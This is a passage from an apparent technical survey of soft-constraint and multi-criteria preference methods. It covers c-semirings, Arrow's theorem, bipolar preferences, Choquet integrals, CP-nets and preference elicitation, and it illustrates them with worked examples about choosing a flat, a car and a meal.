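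1. The solver minimises each criterion separately and finds (0, 10) and (10, 0).
2. It chooses weights that make these two tie, here 10 for each criterion, and looks for a lower total. Both extremes score 100 and the compromise scores 120, so it finds nothing. Had it found an option, it would have repeated this step on either side of it.
3. It then minimises rent alone, with the commute restricted to degrees from 1 to 9. This finds (6, 6).
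4. It repeats the search with the commute restricted to degrees from 1 to 5, finds nothing and stops.

The first two steps find options that some weighted sum selects, and the restricted searches find the rest. Each search also rules out further options in some region, so if time runs out, the solver can report how much of the area between the two extremes is still undecided.

Buchet and colleagues note that problems that are easy with one criterion, such as finding the shortest route, become NP-hard with two. Weighted sums still find some undominated routes quickly, but they miss others. The table shows for how many problems the method found the complete frontier within an hour, using toulbar2 or CPLEX for the individual searches. The last two columns refer to toulbar2.

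| Collection | Problems | toulbar2 | CPLEX | Average number of options found | Share found by weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 400 | 400 | 400 | 8 | 57% |
| Set cover | 120 | 44 | 120 | 29 | 39% |
| Knapsack | 20 | 0 | 20 | 486 | 11% |
| Warehouse location | 20 | 20 | 20 | 98 | 18% |
| Protein design | 109 | 66 | 0 | 13 | 85% |
| Probabilistic models | 26 | 26 | 21 | 14 | 46% |

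In the knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit, only about one in nine of the options came from weighted sums, so someone who explored those problems by adjusting weights would miss most of the compromises. In the protein problems, where the criteria are low energy and few types of amino acid (the building blocks of proteins), most of the options came from weighted sums. For one protein, earlier researchers had proposed a design with seven types, and the frontier contains attractive designs with six and five.

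Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *From Single-Objective to Bi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability Solving*, apply solvers for logical conditions to a similar problem. An earlier method from the same group solved 40 of the 120 set cover problems within 90 minutes each, so CPLEX performs clearly better on those.

A frontier of several hundred options fully solves the mathematical problem but doesn't much help someone who has to choose one. Bistarelli and colleagues suggest setting priorities among the criteria if the user wants fewer options.

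### Orders that no c-semiring allows

A c-semiring allows incomparable degrees, but it does not allow every ordering of them. Wilson (2006), in *A Logic of Soft Constraints based on Partially Ordered Preferences*, objects that this restriction excludes many natural preferences. In his example, Emily, Gerard and Pat are planning a meeting that must suit at least two of them. There are five degrees: 1 if everyone is happy, *e* if only Emily is unhappy, *g* if only Gerard is, *p* if only Pat is, and 0 if two or more are unhappy. The degrees *e*, *g* and *p* are incomparable.

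Suppose one hotel upsets Emily, the only other hotel upsets Gerard, and the date upsets Pat. Whatever they choose, two people are unhappy, so the value should be 0. If a solver removes the hotel variable first, it calculates *e* + *g*, which is 1 because 1 is the only degree at least as good as both. It then combines 1 with *p* and wrongly returns *p*, the value for only Pat being unhappy.

Changing the combination rule can't repair this. In a c-semiring, *e* × *p* must be no better than *e* and no better than *p*, and only 0 meets both conditions. The same goes for *g* × *p*. Distributivity then requires

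*p* = 1 × *p* = (*e* + *g*) × *p* = (*e* × *p*) + (*g* × *p*) = 0,

which is false.

When × is idempotent, the degrees must form a distributive lattice. In a lattice, any two degrees have a lowest degree that is at least as good as both and a highest degree that is at most as good as both. The lattice is distributive if the operations that find these two degrees distribute over each other. Wilson counts more than sixty different orders with seven degrees, including a best and a worst one. Only eight of them are distributive lattices, and ten are not lattices.

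For the meeting, the planners could use the set of happy people as the degree, which gives eight degrees that form a distributive lattice. If they add that leaving only Pat unhappy is worse than leaving only Gerard unhappy, the order is no longer a lattice, so even an ordinary preference can fall outside the framework.

In Wilson's alternative, each constraint sets an upper bound on the degrees of plans. For example, if Gerard dislikes March, any plan for March has a degree of at most *g*. A set of constraints implies another constraint if every assignment of degrees to plans that satisfies the set also satisfies that constraint. A plan with upper bounds *e* and *g* must have degree 0, because no other degree is below both. This definition needs only a partial order with a best and a worst degree, not a combination operation.

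To calculate with such an order, Wilson translates it into sets. In the meeting example, *e*, *g* and *p* become {*e*}, {*g*} and {*p*}, while 1 becomes {*e*, *g*, *p*} and 0 becomes the empty set. The two hotels together now give {*e*, *g*}, which matches none of the five degrees but is distinct from 1. Its intersection with {*p*} is empty, so the solver gets the right answer. Solvers for idempotent c-semirings can therefore handle any finite order after translation. Checking implications is in the same complexity class as for classical constraints.

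We can conclude that the plan has degree 0 only if we know all the degrees. If there might be an unlisted degree above 0 but below both *e* and *g*, the plan could have that degree instead. Wilson defines a second, more cautious logic for this case, in which an upper bound on a plan follows only if one constraint guarantees it by itself.

Both logics ignore repetition, because stating the same upper bound twice adds nothing. They can't add costs, and Wilson says that extending the approach to sums would need major changes. He also acknowledges that the natural ranking of options in his logic suffers from the drowning effect.

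### Can rankings alone produce an overall ranking?

Suppose the tenant gives up on degrees and only ranks the flats on each criterion. Three new flats show what can go wrong:

| Flat | Rent (euros) | Commute (minutes) | Noise (dB) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,050 | 45 | 54 | (1, 3, 2) |
| Y | 1,100 | 35 | 56 | (2, 1, 3) |
| Z | 1,150 | 40 | 52 | (3, 2, 1) |

From best to worst, the flats rank X, Y, Z on rent; Y, Z, X on commute; and Z, X, Y on noise. No flat dominates another. If we let the majority of criteria decide, X beats Y on rent and noise, Y beats Z on rent and commute, and Z beats X on commute and noise. The comparisons form a cycle, so there is no best flat.

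With the tenant's earlier degrees, all three flats tie under the sum, the maximum and leximax. If X's rent fell to 1,000 euros, its total would drop from 6 to 5 and it would come first under the sum rule. But the three rankings would not change, so the majority preferences would still form a cycle. Rankings leave out the size of each difference, which the sum rule uses to break the tie.

A cleverer way of combining rankings won't solve the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved this for voters, and Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny point out that it is easy to move between voting and decisions with several criteria by changing the words. Suppose there are at least two criteria and at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any complete rankings by the criteria into one complete overall ranking. We might ask for two properties:

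- Unanimity: if every criterion ranks *x* above *y*, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

Arrow's theorem states that any rule with both properties has a dictator, a criterion whose strict preferences all appear in the overall ranking. If rent is the dictator, a flat that is one euro cheaper always ranks higher, however long the commute.

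The sum rule avoids this because it violates independence in Arrow's sense. The order it gives two flats can change when a rent changes, even if each criterion still orders them the same way. This helps only if the degrees are meaningful, so a tenant without a common scale can't avoid the problem this way.

A similar restriction appears even with a single decision maker, such as the tenant, who has only one set of criteria and doesn't need a rule for every conceivable ranking. Fargier and Perny require that the preference between two options depend only on which does better in each situation, not on how much better. They prove that, under a few further conditions, the decision maker must be comparing the likelihood of the situations that favour each option. For criteria, this means comparing the importance of the criteria that favour each option.

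Majority voting is one such rule, and it can produce a circle. Fargier and Perny also describe a rule without circles, in which *x* beats *y* if the most important criterion in favour of *x* is more important than any in favour of *y*. If one criterion is more important than all others, it decides the result whenever the options differ on it. If rent, commute and noise are equally important, two options tie whenever each is better on at least one of them, so X, Y and Z all tie.

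### What if the overall ranking may be incomplete?

Arrow's theorem assumes a complete ranking. Allowing incomparable options helps only a little, as Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*. Pareto dominance satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator because no criterion can decide the ranking alone. But if *x* is better than *y* on rent, the overall ranking can only put *x* first or leave the two incomparable. This makes every criterion what Pini and colleagues call a weak dictator.

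With at least two criteria and three options, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator, even if the individual rankings are incomplete. This also holds when the overall ranking is incomplete, provided that all its top options tie or all its bottom options tie. A similar result holds for rules that only select a set of best options.

According to Pini and colleagues, Dubois, Fargier and Perny proved a related theorem for criteria. The overall ranking can be incomplete in any way, but each criterion's own ranking must be complete. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that every criterion strictly ranks at least three options. Under these assumptions, there is always an oligarchy, a group of criteria that together determine the overall ranking, any one of which can block a preference.

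A dictator among criteria makes some trade-offs impossible. If the lower rent always wins, a flat can never rank above one that is a euro cheaper, however much quieter it is and however much shorter its commute. This differs from the objection to a dictator among voters, which is that it is unfair.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that majorities don't form a circle if, among any three options, at least one never comes first, never comes second or never comes third. In the example, X, Y and Z each occupy every place once. If the ranking by noise were X, Z, Y instead, X would never come second, and the majority would give the order X, Y, Z. Pini and colleagues extend this result to incomplete rankings, but a tenant's rankings of the available flats may not meet the condition.

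### Stating which trades are acceptable

The tenant may be able to give more than a ranking but not an exact exchange rate. Suppose the tenant would accept 2 more degrees of commute violation (10 minutes) to save 1 degree of rent violation (50 euros). Written as (rent, commute), (0, 2) is then at least as good as (1, 0). Marinescu and colleagues draw further conclusions from such statements by assuming that a preference still holds if we add the same amounts to both sides or multiply both by the same positive number. They also keep Pareto dominance.

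For A and C, the argument goes as follows:

1. Doubling the statement makes (0, 4) at least as good as (2, 0).
2. Adding 3 degrees of rent to both sides makes (3, 4) at least as good as (5, 0), which is A.
3. C has (3, 3), which dominates (3, 4), so C beats A.

Marinescu and colleagues prove that this reasoning gives the same result as checking every weighted sum that agrees with the statements. Here the statement means that rent must weigh at least twice as much as commute. C has the lower total whenever rent weighs more than 1.5 times as much, so the tenant doesn't need to choose an exact weight. If the tenant would accept only 1 more degree of commute to save 1 of rent, A would win if the weights were equal, and C would win if rent weighed twice as much. The statement would allow both weightings, so A and C would stay incomparable.

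The same statement settles the choice of flat and parking space. Checking every permitted weight is unnecessary, because it is enough to check the extremes. At one extreme only rent counts, and at the other rent counts exactly twice as much as commute. An option beats another if it is at least as good at both extremes and better at one:

| Option | Rent and commute | Rent only | 2 × rent + commute |
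|---|---|---|---|
| A, parking next door | (6, 0) | 6 | 12 |
| A, free parking | (5, 2) | 5 | 12 |
| C, parking next door | (4, 3) | 4 | 11 |
| C, free parking | (3, 5) | 3 | 11 |

C with free parking beats the other three, so one statement reduces the frontier from four options to one. Marinescu and colleagues store the extremes in a matrix. In their tests, this made comparisons up to almost ten times faster than solving a linear program each time.

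In their own example, higher numbers are better and eight options are undominated, ranging from (3, 24) to (14, 6). Once the decision maker states that a unit of the second criterion is worth at least as much as a unit of the first, only (3, 24) and (8, 21) remain. To choose between these, the decision maker only needs to say whether gaining 5 units of the first criterion is worth losing 3 of the second.

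Such statements give the criteria part of a common scale, with a range of exchange rates instead of a single one. A rule that meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem can't use this information. The decision maker can also stop at any point and leave the remaining options incomparable.

The method assumes that an acceptable trade stays acceptable at any size and from any starting point. A tenant who prefers the compromise (6, 6) to both (0, 10) and (10, 0) breaks this assumption. No constant exchange rate fits both preferences, so they would contradict each other if stated as trades. Squaring the degrees first removes the conflict, as it did for the sum rule.

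## Which preferences and trade-offs does a semiring rule out?

A single constraint over all attributes can represent any complete ranking of finitely many options. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) shows how to represent incomplete rankings too. The construction uses one attribute whose values are the options, and gives each option its own degree in a lattice that contains the desired order. The lattice may contain degrees that no option has, so the construction avoids Wilson's objection that some orders of degrees don't fit into a c-semiring.

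Such a constraint needs a table with one row per option, or 10⁵⁰ rows for the school with 50 courses and ten time slots. The practical limits therefore concern rankings that a modeller wants to build from small constraints. The rule that combines these constraints must be associative, so their grouping doesn't matter. It must also be monotone, so adding the same constraint to two options never reverses their order. Finally, adding a constraint must never raise an option's value.

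### Liked features that make up for faults

The last condition is a problem for a tenant who would accept a higher rent for a balcony. In a c-semiring, a balcony constraint cannot raise a flat's value. Bistarelli, Pini and colleagues (2009) conclude in *From soft constraints to bipolar preferences* that soft constraints model only negative preferences. With positive preferences, two liked features together should be better than either alone, and indifference should be the lowest degree, whereas with negative preferences it is the highest.

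Their bipolar structures join two scales at the point of indifference, written □. Below □ is an ordinary c-semiring, and above it is a similar structure in which combining degrees raises the value. A compensation operation combines a negative degree *n* with a positive degree *p*. It must be commutative and monotone, so the result always lies between the two:

*n* = *n* × □ ≤ *n* × *p* ≤ □ × *p* = *p*.

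In their main example, somebody is buying a car and has these preferences:

- red 10, white 0, black −10
- convertible 20, SUV −3
- diesel 10, petrol 0
- a diesel engine in a convertible −20

If the buyer adds everything up, the red petrol convertible ranks first with 30. The diesel version gets 10 + 20 + 10 − 20 = 20. The buyer could instead count only each car's most attractive feature and subtract its faults. The red petrol convertible then gets 20, but so does the white one, because the colour no longer matters once the car is a convertible. The red diesel convertible drops to 20 − 20 = 0.

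Some faults, such as an allergy to a medicine or a room with 100 seats for a class of 150, should outweigh any advantages. Bistarelli and colleagues add a third layer of degrees for these faults, below all the others.

### When the grouping changes the result

Compensation often isn't associative. Suppose a scale runs from −10 to 10 and a solver adds degrees but cuts off anything beyond the ends. For the degrees 10, 10 and −10, the two possible groupings give

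(10 + 10) + (−10) = 10 + (−10) = 0
10 + (10 + (−10)) = 10 + 0 = 10.

The cap discards the second benefit in the first line, but in the second line that benefit cancels the fault before the cap applies. Removing the cap doesn't resolve the conflict for the buyer who counts only the most attractive feature. If *p* and *n* cancel exactly and repeating *p* changes nothing, then (*p* × *p*) × *n* = *p* × *n* = □, but *p* × (*p* × *n*) = *p* × □ = *p*. The same conflict arises when two different benefits *p* and *q* both cancel *n* exactly, since one grouping leaves *p* and the other leaves *q*.

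An option's value would then depend on the order in which the solver reads the constraints. Bistarelli and colleagues prevent this by having the solver combine all the positive degrees, separately combine all the negative ones, and compensate once at the end. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 proposed adding up the pleasures and the pains of an act separately before balancing the two totals. A branch-and-bound solver can work this way if it keeps two subtotals for each partial assignment. To get an upper bound, it adds the best degrees still available to the matching subtotals and then compensates.

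Compensation can be associative if the two scales mirror each other. Bistarelli and colleagues give a construction that starts from the negative degrees and adds an inverse for each one, much as fractions extend the whole numbers. For costs combined by addition, it gives the ordinary positive and negative numbers. The construction requires that the rule for combining negative degrees not be idempotent.

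### Charging for missing benefits

If all degrees are added together, the buyer doesn't need a bipolar structure. Each value can instead get a penalty equal to its distance from the best value in the same constraint. The penalties are then 0 for red, 10 for white and 20 for black, 0 for a convertible and 23 for an SUV, and 0 for diesel and 10 for petrol. A diesel engine in a convertible still has a penalty of 20. The best degrees in the four constraints were 10, 20, 10 and 0, which add up to 40, so every car's total penalty is 40 minus its old value. The red petrol convertible has a penalty of 10 and the diesel version 20, and the ranking of all the cars is the same as before.

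An ordinary weighted problem can therefore let a balcony make up for high rent. But the modeller has to know in advance how good each constraint can get, and the result no longer shows whether the buyer likes the winning car or only dislikes it less than the others.

With other rules, the translation can reverse a ranking. In another example from Bistarelli and colleagues, positive degrees add up but only the worst negative degree counts. Someone likes four features with strengths 2, 1, 2.4 and 0.5. One option has the first two features and the other has the last two:

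| | First option | Second option | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits present | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 | first |
| Worst missing benefit | −2.4 | −2 | second |

For yes-or-no features, the ranking provably survives if both rules are strictly monotonic and correspond to each other, as two sums do. The maximum rule isn't strictly monotonic because it counts only the largest violation. For flat A that is the high rent, so a missing balcony with a degree of violation of 2 wouldn't change the flat's overall score.

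### Strict priority between criteria

A planner might rank options by a fuzzy degree of satisfaction and use cost only to break ties. An option with satisfaction 0.8 and cost 10, written ⟨0.8, 10⟩, then beats ⟨0.5, 1⟩. If a further constraint gives both options ⟨0.3, 0⟩, they become ⟨0.3, 10⟩ and ⟨0.3, 1⟩, because satisfaction combines by the minimum and costs add up. The second option now wins. A solver that had already discarded the second option would return one that costs ten times as much and is no more satisfactory.

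No c-semiring allows such a reversal, because × is always monotone. Fuzzy combination takes the minimum, so combining 0.3 with either 0.8 or 0.5 gives 0.3, and the difference between them is lost. *Partial valuation structures for qualitative soft constraints* (Schiendorfer, Knapp and colleagues, 2015) calls a degree collapsing if combining it with two degrees, one better than the other, can give the same result. Any degree *m* that is below perfect and has *m* × *m* = *m* is collapsing, because combining *m* with the perfect degree also gives *m*. Every fuzzy degree below 1 is therefore collapsing, while among costs only ∞ is.

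In 2013, Gadducci, Hölzl, Monreale and Wirsing proposed a repair, later adopted by Schiendorfer and colleagues, that requires the second degree of a pair to be the worst possible whenever the first is collapsing. When cost comes first and satisfaction second, this affects only options with infinite cost, which are unacceptable anyway. When satisfaction comes first, it affects almost every option. Cost can then matter only among options that satisfy the first criterion perfectly, so the pair ⟨0.8, 10⟩ isn't allowed. The repaired structure obeys the axioms, but it still can't express the planner's original ranking.

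*Residuation for Soft Constraints* (Gadducci and Santini, 2021) extends the repair to any number of criteria, including infinite lists. Every entry after the first collapsing one must be the worst degree. The paper also defines a form of subtraction, which solvers need to move costs between constraints. When the first of two costs has strict priority, subtracting (4, 2) from (3, 6) means finding the least we must add to (4, 2) to make it at least as bad as (3, 6). The answer is (0, 0), because (4, 2) is already worse on the first cost. Under Pareto dominance it would be (0, 4), because the second cost is compared separately.

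This subtraction isn't always exact. Taking (3, 4) from (5, 1) gives (2, 0), but adding (3, 4) back gives (5, 4). The exact difference is (2, −3), so the structure isn't fair in Cooper and Schiex's sense unless we enlarge it to include such pairs. Gadducci and Santini also use subtraction to estimate how much accuracy a solver loses when it splits a large table during variable elimination, but they report no experiments.

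Schiendorfer and colleagues needed the worst violation to come first. In their example, a waste incinerator, a biogas plant and an electric car share a schedule that should first minimise the worst gap between supply and demand over several periods, and then respect the three participants' wishes. Under the maximum rule, those wishes would have no effect whenever any gap exceeded the tolerance. They replaced the maximum with the *p*-th root of a sum of *p*-th powers, which has no collapsing degrees. As with leximax, a high enough power preserves every strict preference of the maximum rule if the levels of violation are far enough apart.

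However, replacing the maximum with the sum of powers changes what the participants can influence. Gaps of (0, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 3) tie under the maximum rule, so under strict priority the participants' wishes would decide between the two schedules. With the sum of powers, the first schedule always ranks higher, whatever the participants want.

### Priorities that are only partly ordered

A c-semiring requires a best value for every pair of degrees, and a valuation structure requires a total order. A partial valuation structure requires neither. It consists of a partially ordered set of degrees and a commutative, associative and monotone combination rule. Combining the best degree with any other degree leaves the other degree unchanged. MiniBrass, the modelling language from Schiendorfer and colleagues, uses these structures.

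In their hospital example, a planner wants two nurses on the night shift, nurse 2 off nights, and nurse 3 off duty. These three wishes can't all be met. The first matters more than either of the others, which the planner hasn't compared with each other. The degree of a rota is the collection of wishes it breaks. A rota becomes worse if it breaks an additional wish, or if it breaks a more important wish in place of a less important one.

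For the wishes *n*, 2 and 3, breaking only *n* is incomparable with breaking both 2 and 3. Each of these outcomes is better than breaking *n* and 2, and also better than breaking *n* and 3. There is therefore no lowest degree that is at least as good as the degrees of these last two outcomes, but + in a c-semiring would have to return one.

Weights would settle comparisons that the planner left open. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, breaking constraint *n* is as bad as breaking constraints 2 and 3 together, and with weights of 3, 1 and 1 it is worse. MiniBrass also offers a stricter order in which one important violation outweighs any number of less important ones.

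The collections have to count repetitions. Suppose wish *a* is more important than wish *b*, so that {*a*} is worse than {*b*}. If repetition made no difference, adding *a* to both collections would give {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}. Monotonicity would then make {*a*} no better than {*a*, *b*}, so breaking *a* alone would be no better than breaking both wishes. If an algorithm requires the + of a c-semiring, the solver can use sets of undominated degrees, as it can for a Pareto frontier.

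MiniBrass translates a user's preferences into MiniZinc, a general modelling language that many solvers can read. In 2018, Schiendorfer and colleagues tested it on 28 instances of five problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. The table shows the average time in seconds that the solver Gecode needed with the partial order and with weights:

| Problem | Partial order | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Project scheduling | 12.7 | 0.3 |
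| On-call rota | 220.5 | 133.3 |
| Group photo | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Queens puzzle with preferences | 3.5 | 210.0 |
| Film shooting schedule | 7.8 | 158.9 |

Across the solvers Schiendorfer and colleagues compared, weights were faster on about 88% of the instances. The queens result depends mainly on one puzzle out of three, which reached the time limit. They suggest that the partial order can be faster because fewer options count as improvements, so the solver can stop earlier. These searches returned only one optimal option. Finding all the undominated options took about three times as long on average and required the stricter order.

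The choice of solver also mattered. On the weighted versions, toulbar2 proved its solution optimal for all seven on-call rotas, while the other five solvers each did so for four. But toulbar2 solved none of the eight project scheduling problems, which each of the others solved in less than a second on average.

### Averages and other graded compromises

People often want something between adding up all the violations and counting only the worst, but an average doesn't provide it. If the number of constraints is fixed, the average ranks options exactly as the sum does. Averaging also fails as a combination rule because the result depends on which violations are combined first. Averaging flat A's violations of 5, 0 and 0 two at a time gives 1.25 if we start with the 5 and a 0, and 2.5 if we start with the two zeros. A satisfied constraint also lowers the average violation, which amounts to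 a bonus.

An associative compromise has little room. Schiendorfer and colleagues cite a theorem by Bohnenblust about rules on the non-negative numbers. Suppose that such a rule satisfies the axioms of a partial valuation structure with 0 as the best degree, and that multiplying all the degrees by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant. Then the rule is either the maximum or

(*r*ᵖ + *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*) for some *p* > 0.

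The only thing left to choose is the power.

An ordered weighted average gives up associativity. Ronald Yager introduced it in 1988. We sort the violations from worst to best and multiply them by fixed weights that add up to 1. The weights belong to places in the sorted list and not to attributes. With weights 1, 0 and 0 the result is the maximum, and with equal weights it is the ordinary average. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the flats get

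A: 0.5 · 5 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.25 · 0 = 2.5
B: 0.5 · 3 + 0.25 · 3 + 0.25 · 3 = 3
C: 0.5 · 3 + 0.25 · 3 + 0.25 · 0 = 2.25.

The order is C, A, B. These weights give a quarter of the total plus a quarter of the worst violation, so the rule weights the two equally. With the linear degrees unchanged, it also selects the compromise flat, with degrees (6, 6) for rent and commute, over the flats with (0, 10) and (10, 0). With no noise violation, the compromise gets 4.5 and each of the extremes gets 5.

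The ranking of A and C now depends on noise, even when both are equally loud:

| Noise | A | C | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | (5 + 5) / 4 = 2.5 | (6 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 | C |
| 62 dB, degree 6 | (11 + 6) / 4 = 4.25 | (12 + 6) / 4 = 4.5 | A |

On the loud street, noise is the worst violation for both flats, so only their totals differ. This breaks preferential independence, so no sum of separate functions for rent, commute and noise can reproduce the ranking.

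A modeller could keep the semiring for the individual violations and apply the average only at the end. Branch and bound still works because lowering a violation never raises the average, so lower bounds on the separate violations give a lower bound on the result. But variable elimination can no longer keep just the best value at each step. For example, a solver that has graded only rent and commute, and scores the missing noise as 0, would keep C and discard A. If noise then adds a degree of 6 to both, A is the better flat.

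For these weights, the solver can store the total and the worst violation as a pair. Pairs combine associatively, but neither A's pair (5, 5) nor C's pair (6, 3) dominates the other, so the solver has to keep both. The number of undominated pairs can grow with every attribute. Moving costs between constraints is also unsafe, because it preserves the total but can change the worst violation.

### Weights for groups of criteria

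An ordered weighted average treats all criteria alike. A Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, instead gives a weight to every group of criteria. The empty group has weight 0, the group of all criteria has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. This can represent the tenant who minds street noise more when the commute is long:

| Group | Weight |
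|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 |
| Commute | 0.2 |
| Noise | 0.1 |
| Rent and commute | 0.7 |
| Rent and noise | 0.6 |
| Commute and noise | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 |

Commute and noise together weigh 0.5, which is more than the sum of their separate weights, 0.2 + 0.1. To calculate the value of a flat, we go up the violation scale from 0 and multiply the length of each stretch by the weight of the group of criteria whose violations reach that far. C violates rent and commute by 3 each, so its value is 3 · 0.7 = 2.1. A violates only rent, by 5, so its value is 5 · 0.5 = 2.5. On the quiet street, the tenant therefore prefers C, the cheaper flat.

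At 56 dB, noise has a violation of 3. A's rent and noise violations both reach 3, and only the rent violation continues from 3 to 5, so A's value becomes 3 · 0.6 + 2 · 0.5 = 2.8. C, like B, now has three violations of 3, so its value is 3 · 1 = 3. Therefore, on the loud street, the tenant pays 100 euros more to save 15 minutes, as in the earlier example.

A weighted average is a Choquet integral in which the weight of a group of criteria is the sum of its members' weights. In an ordered weighted average, the weight of a group depends only on its size. Without such restrictions, each group needs its own weight, which means 1,022 weights for ten criteria. As with the ordered weighted average, the final value of a Choquet integral can be computed only once all the violations are known.

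For this tenant, a single constraint over commute and noise captures the same interaction within the sum rule. The Choquet integral is more useful when the interactions involve too many criteria to fit in a small scope.

### Red wine if meat

A diner who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish can also use a single constraint over both attributes. The constraint needs a degree for each pair, but the diner has said only which wine is better with which dish. A CP-net (conditional preference network) represents such statements directly. For each attribute, the user names its parents, which are the other attributes the preference depends on, and then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values.

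Domshlak and colleagues explain that each statement applies only when all else is equal. "Red wine if meat" compares two meals that both contain meat and differ only in the wine. Changing one attribute to a less preferred value is a worsening flip, and one option beats another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. If the diner also prefers meat to fish, there is a chain through all four meals:

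meat and red → meat and white → fish and white → fish and red.

Meat with the wrong wine therefore ranks above fish with the right wine. The diner never compared those two meals directly, but the general preference for meat also applies when both meals come with white wine.

CP-nets can't express a trade-off between attributes. Suppose the tenant prefers lower rents and shorter commutes. Flat A has the shorter commute and flat C the lower rent. Every route from one to the other improves one attribute and worsens the other, so no chain of worsening flips connects them in either direction. The sum rule can rank these flats with an exchange rate between rent and commute, which a CP-net can't represent. Domshlak and colleagues use a related argument to prove that some soft constraint problems have no equivalent CP-net. If two adjacent options in a complete ranking differ in several attributes,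 a chain between them would need another option ranked between them, and there is none.

CP-nets can also express cyclic preferences, which no c-semiring order allows. If attributes are parents of each other, the flips can form a cycle, so that two options each beat the other. If we treat the options in a cycle as tied, an equivalent soft constraint problem always exists, but building it can take too long.

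The reason is that the two formalisms make different tasks easy. For CP-nets in which no attribute depends on itself through its parents, the costs are:

| Task | CP-net | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Find a best option | linear time | NP-hard |
| Compare two options | NP-hard | linear in the number of constraints, if scopes are small |

A diner finds the best meal in a CP-net by choosing the main course first and then the wine that suits it. Comparing two options is harder because it requires searching for a chain of flips, whereas with soft constraints it only requires calculating two values. If we could always translate a CP-net into soft constraints in polynomial time, we could compare its options in polynomial time, and therefore solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

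If a hard constraint rules out the ideal meal, for example because the restaurant has run out of it, the diner has to compare the remaining meals. Each preference statement in the CP-net can itself be replaced with a hard constraint, such as "if meat, then red wine". The solutions are then exactly the options that no other option beats, even when the CP-net has cycles. But if the restaurant has no red wine and no fish, these constraints have no solution, although meat with white wine is still available.

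Domshlak and colleagues therefore approximate acyclic CP-nets by weighted constraints. An attribute that isn't a parent gets weight 1. A parent's weight is the sum, over the attributes that depend on it, of each attribute's weight times its number of values. Wine has weight 1 and two values, so the main course has weight 2. A preferred value adds no penalty, and the other value adds a penalty equal to the attribute's weight. The four meals then have penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in the order of the chain. The main course has enough weight that a better wine match can't make up for a worse dish.

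Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, prove that the weighted ranking keeps every strict preference of the CP-net and takes linear time to compare two options. They also give a second approximation, based on a lexicographic order, and combine the two into one that is closer to the CP-net. According to the paper, one earlier method ranked options by the positions of attributes in the network and had trouble with hard constraints. Another, the UCP-net, used numbers but could take exponential time to build when an attribute had many neighbours.

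The drawback of the weighted ranking is that it orders options that the CP-net leaves unordered. Suppose the diner also prefers cake to fruit, whatever the rest of the meal. Dessert gets weight 1, so meat with red wine and fruit has a penalty of 1, and fish with white wine and cake has a penalty of 2. The meat meal therefore ranks first, although the diner has never said whether a better main course is worth a worse dessert. A dessert weight of 3 would fit all the diner's statements equally well but rank the fish meal first.

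## Where do the numbers come from, and do people combine preferences this way?

The diner who preferred cake to fruit never said how much dessert matters compared with the main course, but the weighted approximation needed a number for it. Someone has to supply such numbers, either by answering questions or by giving a program examples of good options so it can work the numbers out. Even if the numbers are right, the rule chosen to combine them may not match how people form an overall judgement.

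### Asking only when the answer matters

A solver can often find the best option without knowing every degree. Gelain, Pini and colleagues study problems with missing degrees in *Elicitation strategies for soft constraint problems with missing preferences* (2010). Degrees may be missing because the user finds them tedious to provide or wants to keep them private. An option is possibly optimal if it is best for at least one way of filling in the missing degrees, and necessarily optimal if it is best for every way. A possibly optimal option always exists, but a necessarily optimal one may not.

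Suppose the tenant hasn't yet graded a noise level of 56 dB, which only flat B has. Under the sum rule, A has a total of 5, C has 6, and B has 6 plus the missing degree. The missing degree can't lower B's total, so A is necessarily optimal and there is no need to ask the tenant for it.

Suppose the tenant has graded the noise but not a 45-minute commute. A's total is still 5, while C's is 3 plus the missing degree and B's is 6 plus the same degree. C is best if the degree is below 2 and A is best if it is above 2, so both are possibly optimal and neither is necessarily optimal. B can't be best because it is already worse than A. Under the maximum rule, B is also possibly optimal, because it ties with C whatever the missing degree is.

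To check whether a question is needed, the solver can calculate the problem's best value twice, first treating every missing degree as fully satisfactory and then as unacceptable. Gelain and colleagues prove that if some option is acceptable in the second case, a necessarily optimal option exists exactly when the two values are equal. Under the sum rule, both values are 5 when the noise degree is missing, but they are 3 and 5 when the commute degree is missing.

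The simplest procedure treats missing degrees as full satisfaction, finds the best option and asks for that option's missing degrees. It repeats this until the best option has no missing degrees. No other option can then beat it, because further answers can only make the others worse. In the commute example, the solver first finds C, with a total of 3, and asks about the commute. The tenant answers 3, C's total rises to 6, and A wins after one question.

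Gelain and colleagues compared this procedure with others that ask questions during a branch-and-bound search. For fuzzy constraints, the solver can ask for only the worst missing degree of an option, since no other missing degree can affect the option's value. When costs are added, it may have to ask for them one at a time until the total exceeds the best known total.

The experiments covered 16 strategies for fuzzy constraints and 32 for weighted ones, usually on problems with ten attributes and five values per attribute. No people took part, and a program generated the degrees at random, with 100 problems for each setting. The table shows some of the strategies that did best when every degree was missing at the start.

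| Rule | Who picks the next value to try | Degrees asked for | Degrees the user must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | solver | about 10% | up to 60% |
| Weighted | solver | under 50% | about 70% |
| Weighted | user, looking at one attribute alone | 40% | about 60% |
| Weighted | user, taking earlier choices into account | about 30% | almost all |

The last two columns differ because someone who names the worst of ten degrees gives one number but has to think about all ten. For fuzzy problems, a simple baseline that chose degrees to ask about at random had to ask about nearly all of them.

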